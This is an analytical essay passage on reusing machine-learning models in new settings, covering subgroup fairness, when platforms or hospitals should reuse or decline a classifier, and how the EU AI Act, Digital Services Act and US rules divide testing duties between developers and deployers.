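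### The case for reuse

Platforms and hospitals often can't train their own models instead. The teenagers' platform would have to label 25,000 posts to find 500 toxic ones by random sampling. A new platform may not have that many posts, and Sheth and colleagues point out that many new platforms lack good labelled data and have to borrow it from older ones.

A purely local model can hurt small groups most. If speakers of a minority dialect write 5% of teenage posts, a random sample of 5,000 posts will include about 250 of theirs, of which perhaps five are toxic. A classifier can't learn much about abuse in the dialect from five examples. A shared model that was also trained on examples of the dialect from elsewhere may work better for these speakers, provided its labels reflect what they mean. Giving each group its own model doesn't solve the shortage of examples. McConvey and colleagues note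 that such models need large samples and fall back towards the shared model when a group is small.

Pooling data is no guarantee, though. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care records from one hospital, then added 1,000 more from the same hospital or from one of eleven others. More local records usually helped, but records from some other hospital often helped more. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but nearly every addition lowered it for patients recorded as "other". (Only about 5% of that hospital's patients were in this category, so a test set of 400 would contain about 20 of them, and some of the decline may be chance.)

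Surprisingly, neither the number of patients from a group nor their similarity to local patients reliably predicted which added records would help. Added records tended to help a group when they brought the model's average prediction for that group closer to the true rate. Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing data well and then recalibrating works best, and that this also improves the worst outcomes. Their averages support the second claim only for white patients. For "other" patients, the worst choice of hospital lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points without recalibration and by 13 points with it.

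Separate models also cost more to maintain, since each requires fresh labels, retraining and someone who understands it. According to McConvey and colleagues, public institutions with tight budgets struggle to keep the data scientists that in-house models require. A neglected local model can become worse than a shared one that somebody updates. Reuse saves money on training, but the deployer still has to pay for local testing.

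### When to reuse and when to decline

Reuse is reasonable if the following conditions hold:

- The score measures what the deployer wants to act on.
- The model has passed a test on local labels, with limits on each kind of error that the deployer set beforehand for each group.
- The deployer can change the threshold, and can switch the model off if later tests go badly.
- People can notice and reverse wrong decisions before they do serious harm.
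- The model does better than what the deployer would realistically use instead.

The second condition is the hardest to meet for small groups. If the platform can't collect enough posts in a minority dialect to test the classifier, it can at least avoid penalizing anyone on the basis of a flag alone. The limits should be stricter when a wrong flag does more harm. A court deciding whether to detain someone needs far stronger evidence than a forum that uses scores to decide which comments a volunteer reads first.

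The classifier with the higher threshold is unsuitable for the teenagers' platform. It would flag about 5,450 of the 50,000 teenage posts each day, and the moderators can review only 2,000. Without review, about 4,900 harmless posts a day would lead to a penalty or a message to a parent. The retrained version would flag about 1,750 posts a day, so the moderators could review them all. Using it with human review would be defensible if a new test confirmed its error rates.

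The platform should decline the model if the platform's main problem is polite exclusion, or if the classifier does not receive the context that separates a joke from a threat. It should also decline if the vendor forbids local testing and a teenager could lose an account over a wrong flag. The vendor's good results elsewhere and the money already spent on the licence do not make up for that. The platform should decline too if the corrected classifier still exceeds the error limits set in advance, because relaxing them then would defeat their purpose.

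A platform that declines one use of a classifier can still consider a narrower one. Suppose teenagers report some posts, and 40% of the reported posts are toxic. If the classifier had the same error rates on these posts at the higher threshold, 79% of its flags would be correct. Moderators could read the flagged reports first and the rest later the same day, so a toxic post that the classifier missed would be delayed by a few hours. If the classifier doesn't work well enough for this either, the platform can read reports in the order they arrive, make blocking easier and spend the licence fee on another moderator.

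## Who must check that a model fits its context

The developer of the Twitter classifier knows that adults labelled the tweets and that nobody compared its errors across age groups. The owner of the teenagers' platform knows who writes the posts and that a flag may send a message to a parent. A useful check needs both kinds of knowledge, but each company may in good faith leave it to the other, and then nobody tests the classifier on teenagers' posts. The developer cannot see those posts and may expect customers to do their own testing. The owner has paid for a finished product that came with fairness results, and may assume from them that the testing is done.

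A law can specify who must do the check. In Ewert's case, Canada's Supreme Court held that the prison service using the scores had to check them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides the work between developer and deployer in much more detail, though most of the relevant duties do not apply yet.

### The EU's division of duties

The Act's most demanding rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include those for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. The table summarises the Act's current wording, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

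| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Developer | Use data that represent the people the system is meant for and suit the setting where it is meant to be used |
| 13 | Developer | Supply instructions that state the intended purpose, the tested accuracy, anything known that could reduce it and, when appropriate, results for particular groups |
| 25 | Anyone who rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes a system in certain ways | Take over the developer's duties |
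| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, supply suitable input data, monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk |
| 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Before first use, assess the risks to the groups likely to be affected |

Article 10(4) comes closest to describing the portability trap. The developer's data must account for the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system is intended to be used. The developer therefore has to consider only settings within the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the developer intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

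Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data that reflect the intended setting is presumed to comply with Article 10(4). The presumption covers only that paragraph. A recruitment model trained on local records of biased hiring decisions could benefit from it, but the developer would still have to look for the bias and correct it under other parts of Article 10.

The deployer's duties are weaker. Article 26(4) requires deployers to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, to the extent that they control the data. An employer could meet this duty by supplying complete, up-to-date applications from everyone who applied, without learning that the model shortlists women half as often as men. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, but does not explicitly require them to test it locally on labelled cases and measure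 error rates for each group.

Article 27 requires more of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers. They must identify who is likely to be affected "in the specific context" and what harm could result. But the article lets them rely on an earlier assessment in "similar cases". If a second town copies the first town's assessment without checking whether its residents are similar, it falls into the same portability trap as it would by reusing a model, because the assessment was written for a different context.

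### Dates and missing standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. (Article 42 is in a part of the Act that the Omnibus did not postpone, but until the main duties apply there is little for it to do.)

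Systems already on the market before the relevant date are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Moving a model to a new population does not change its design, so on that wording a private employer could start using a 2026 recruitment model in a new region in 2029 and remain outside the rules. This gap is serious because most people fall into the portability trap by reusing a model without redesigning it.

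Developers also lack detailed guidance on what counts as "sufficiently representative". European standards bodies were due to write technical standards by April 2025 but missed that deadline and a later one. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, had appeared and the rest were still in development.

### The nursing model under the Act

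Suppose an employer uses the model for screening nursing applications to fill IT jobs after December 2027, and no exemption for older systems applies. The first question is whether the model is high-risk. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. The model could still be high-risk if a recruiter made the final choice. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) notes that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision. The Act exempts some minor tools, such as those for narrow procedural tasks, but never a system that profiles people. A model that scores applicants on their likely performance almost certainly profiles them.

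Responsibility also depends on the purpose that the developer stated. If the developer sold the model for "screening job applicants", that purpose includes IT jobs, and the developer should have used suitable data and tested the model for that use. If the instructions say "nursing applications", the employer is using the model outside its purpose and breaking the duty to follow the instructions.

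It is less clear whether the employer also takes on the developer's duties. Article 25 transfers them to anyone who repurposes a system in a way that makes it high-risk, but the nursing model was already high-risk. The duties would therefore pass to the employer only if it rebranded the model or made a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as an unplanned change to the system that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining the model for IT jobs would very probably qualify. Running IT applications through unchanged software arguably would not, because the employer has changed only how the system is used. However, a court could decide that the new purpose is itself the change. The Commission said in its draft guidelines of May 2026 that it was preparing separate guidance on Article 25.

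On either reading, before using the model for IT jobs, the employer must persuade the developer to extend the model's purpose and test for it, or become the provider and do this itself. Enforcement is the weak point. Developers of recruitment systems assess their own compliance, without an outside body. Applicants must be told that a high-risk system is involved in the decision, but the Act gives them no general right to see its error rates, so a rejected programmer would struggle to discover that the model was built for nurses.

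### The moderation tool

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include moderating posts on a social platform, so the duties in the table would almost certainly not apply to the teenagers' classifier. But if a company used the same classifier to score its employees' messages and discipline those with high scores, it would be monitoring workers' behaviour, which is on the list. Article 25 would then make the company the provider, because it would have turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one.

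A different law, the Digital Services Act, covers moderation and requires all but small platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Qualified staff must also supervise decisions on users' complaints. The reporting duty would force the owner to measure the model's accuracy, but a single error rate for the whole platform can hide the gap in accuracy between adults and teenagers.

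Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, and pay for independent audits. Under the Omnibus, these assessments and audits are the starting point for checking any AI system built into such a platform. A small platform for teenagers would have no comparable audit, even if its classifier made far more mistakes.

### American rules

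The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations following it should document a system's intended purposes and the settings where they will use it, measure its performance in similar conditions, and document how far the results can be generalised beyond the conditions in which the system was developed. This addresses the portability trap more directly than Article 26 does, and it applies to any AI system, including a moderation tool. But the framework is voluntary, so it carries no penalty for platforms that ignore it. In July 2025 the Trump administration called for a revision to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Such a revision could leave the advice on context intact but make the framework a weaker guide to fairness between groups.

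Federal agencies received firmer instructions in April 2025, when a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, gave them a year to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include pre-deployment testing that reflects expected real-world outcomes, an impact assessment and continued monitoring. An agency that cannot access a vendor's model must test it another way, such as by sending the vendor test data and getting the results back. The memorandum allows waivers, and it does not bind private employers or county courts. It replaced one the previous administration had issued only a year earlier, so a vendor that sells to agencies should check which instructions are current.

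For medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly regulates the manufacturer. It reviews a device for a stated use, and in draft guidance from January 2025 it recommends test data that represent the intended patients, with results for subgroups. This process does not require each hospital to repeat the test on its own patients. Since a 2022 change in the law, however, manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve a plan for changes to a device in advance. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, these plans can include adjustments for a particular clinical site.

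A 2024 civil-rights rule requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This requirement took effect in May 2025. A hospital that checked only a tool's listed inputs could miss an X-ray model that infers a patient's age from the image.

### Narrow purposes

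The duties the EU imposes depend on the intended purpose, so a developer can reduce them by stating a narrow one. For example, it can label a product "for nursing applications only" while its sales team tells IT employers that the product works for everyone.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to prevent a version of this. If a developer presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or product positioning promote them. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, warns that this may be a demanding standard for companies that market general-purpose AI for work such as recruitment. The standard seems fair, since a company that advertises a use can be expected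 to test for it. But the guidelines are not binding, and they deal with whether a system is high-risk, which is not in doubt for the nursing model. For that model, the Act's definition of intended purpose is more useful because it includes sales materials and statements.

When Article 25 makes someone else the provider, the original developer has to help. Under the Omnibus, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing, with fines for refusing. But a developer that has clearly said its system must not become a high-risk one does not have to give any of this help. That is reasonable towards a company that ignored a plain warning, but it means that the provider responsible for the system may know very little about the model scoring people.

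When a developer honestly states a narrow purpose for a model, deployers can see where the evidence stops. The statement would be more useful if the developer also gave the reason for each exclusion. For example, a deployer could run a local test if the developer hasn't tested the model on programmers, but should rule out that use if the developer has tested it and found that it ranked women too low. The better model cards already give some of this information.

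### Small deployers

Many deployers don't have enough data to run a convincing test alone. Suppose an employer gets 200 IT applications a year, 40 of them from women, and the model shortlists about 30% of applicants. The margin of error on the shortlisting rate for women is about 14 percentage points, so the employer could detect only a very large disparity. Checking whether the model rejects good candidates is even harder, because the employer never sees how the rejected ones would have performed.

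If 20 similar employers pooled their applications, they would have 800 from women, and the margin would shrink to about three points. A trade association or regulator could hold the pooled applications as a shared test set, run each vendor's model on it and publish the results. It would have to keep the applications secret to protect privacy and to prevent vendors from training on them. The average result across these 20 employers may not apply to another employer, which should still compare its own applicants with those in the pool.

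EU law makes it difficult to run shared tests for bias against some groups. The Omnibus lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But they may not let other parties access the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends. Employers would therefore struggle to pool records of ethnicity or keep them for a repeat test. Age and sex do not count as sensitive data, so ordinary data protection law governs comparisons between teenagers and adults or between women and men.

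A contract can supply some of what a small deployer lacks. The buyer could ask for:

- error rates for each group, with the number of cases behind them;
- a trial period in which it may test the model on its own data;
- notice before the developer retrains the model or changes a threshold;
- the right to leave without penalty if the model exceeds agreed error limits.

A small buyer has little power to demand such terms. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but not between the provider and an ordinary deployer. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for those supplier contracts. Similar terms for deployers would help, especially if large public buyers adopted them first and vendors then offered them to everyone.

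### Reuse that strict duties may prevent

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mainly delayed those demands. Raposo is largely right about the Omnibus, which postponed the duties on context by a year or more and left their substance mostly unchanged, though it simplified the paperwork for smaller companies. Whether the duties are excessive depends on what deployers would do otherwise. A clinic that gives up a tested screening tool because of the paperwork may go back to a slower and less accurate process, and its patients would be worse off.

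The rules on modification could also discourage the best remedy, which is retraining the model on local data. Suppose a hospital uses the nursing model for its stated purpose, finds that it underrates local women and retrains it on local applications. If the developer had not planned for this change and it affects the model's compliance, the hospital becomes the provider and must write documentation and complete a conformity assessment. Reporting the problem and waiting for the developer to fix it would be much less work, even if the fix took a year.

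The Act partly solves this problem, because a change that the developer foresaw in its original assessment is not a substantial modification. The developer could plan for local retraining from the start, specifying which data a customer may use, which tests the new version must pass and when to go back to the old one. Such a plan would resemble the FDA's plans for approved changes. The uptake of Epic's revised sepsis model suggests that customers would retrain locally if they could. The plan should also require a local test after retraining, since even the tuned copies of Epic's model needed different thresholds.
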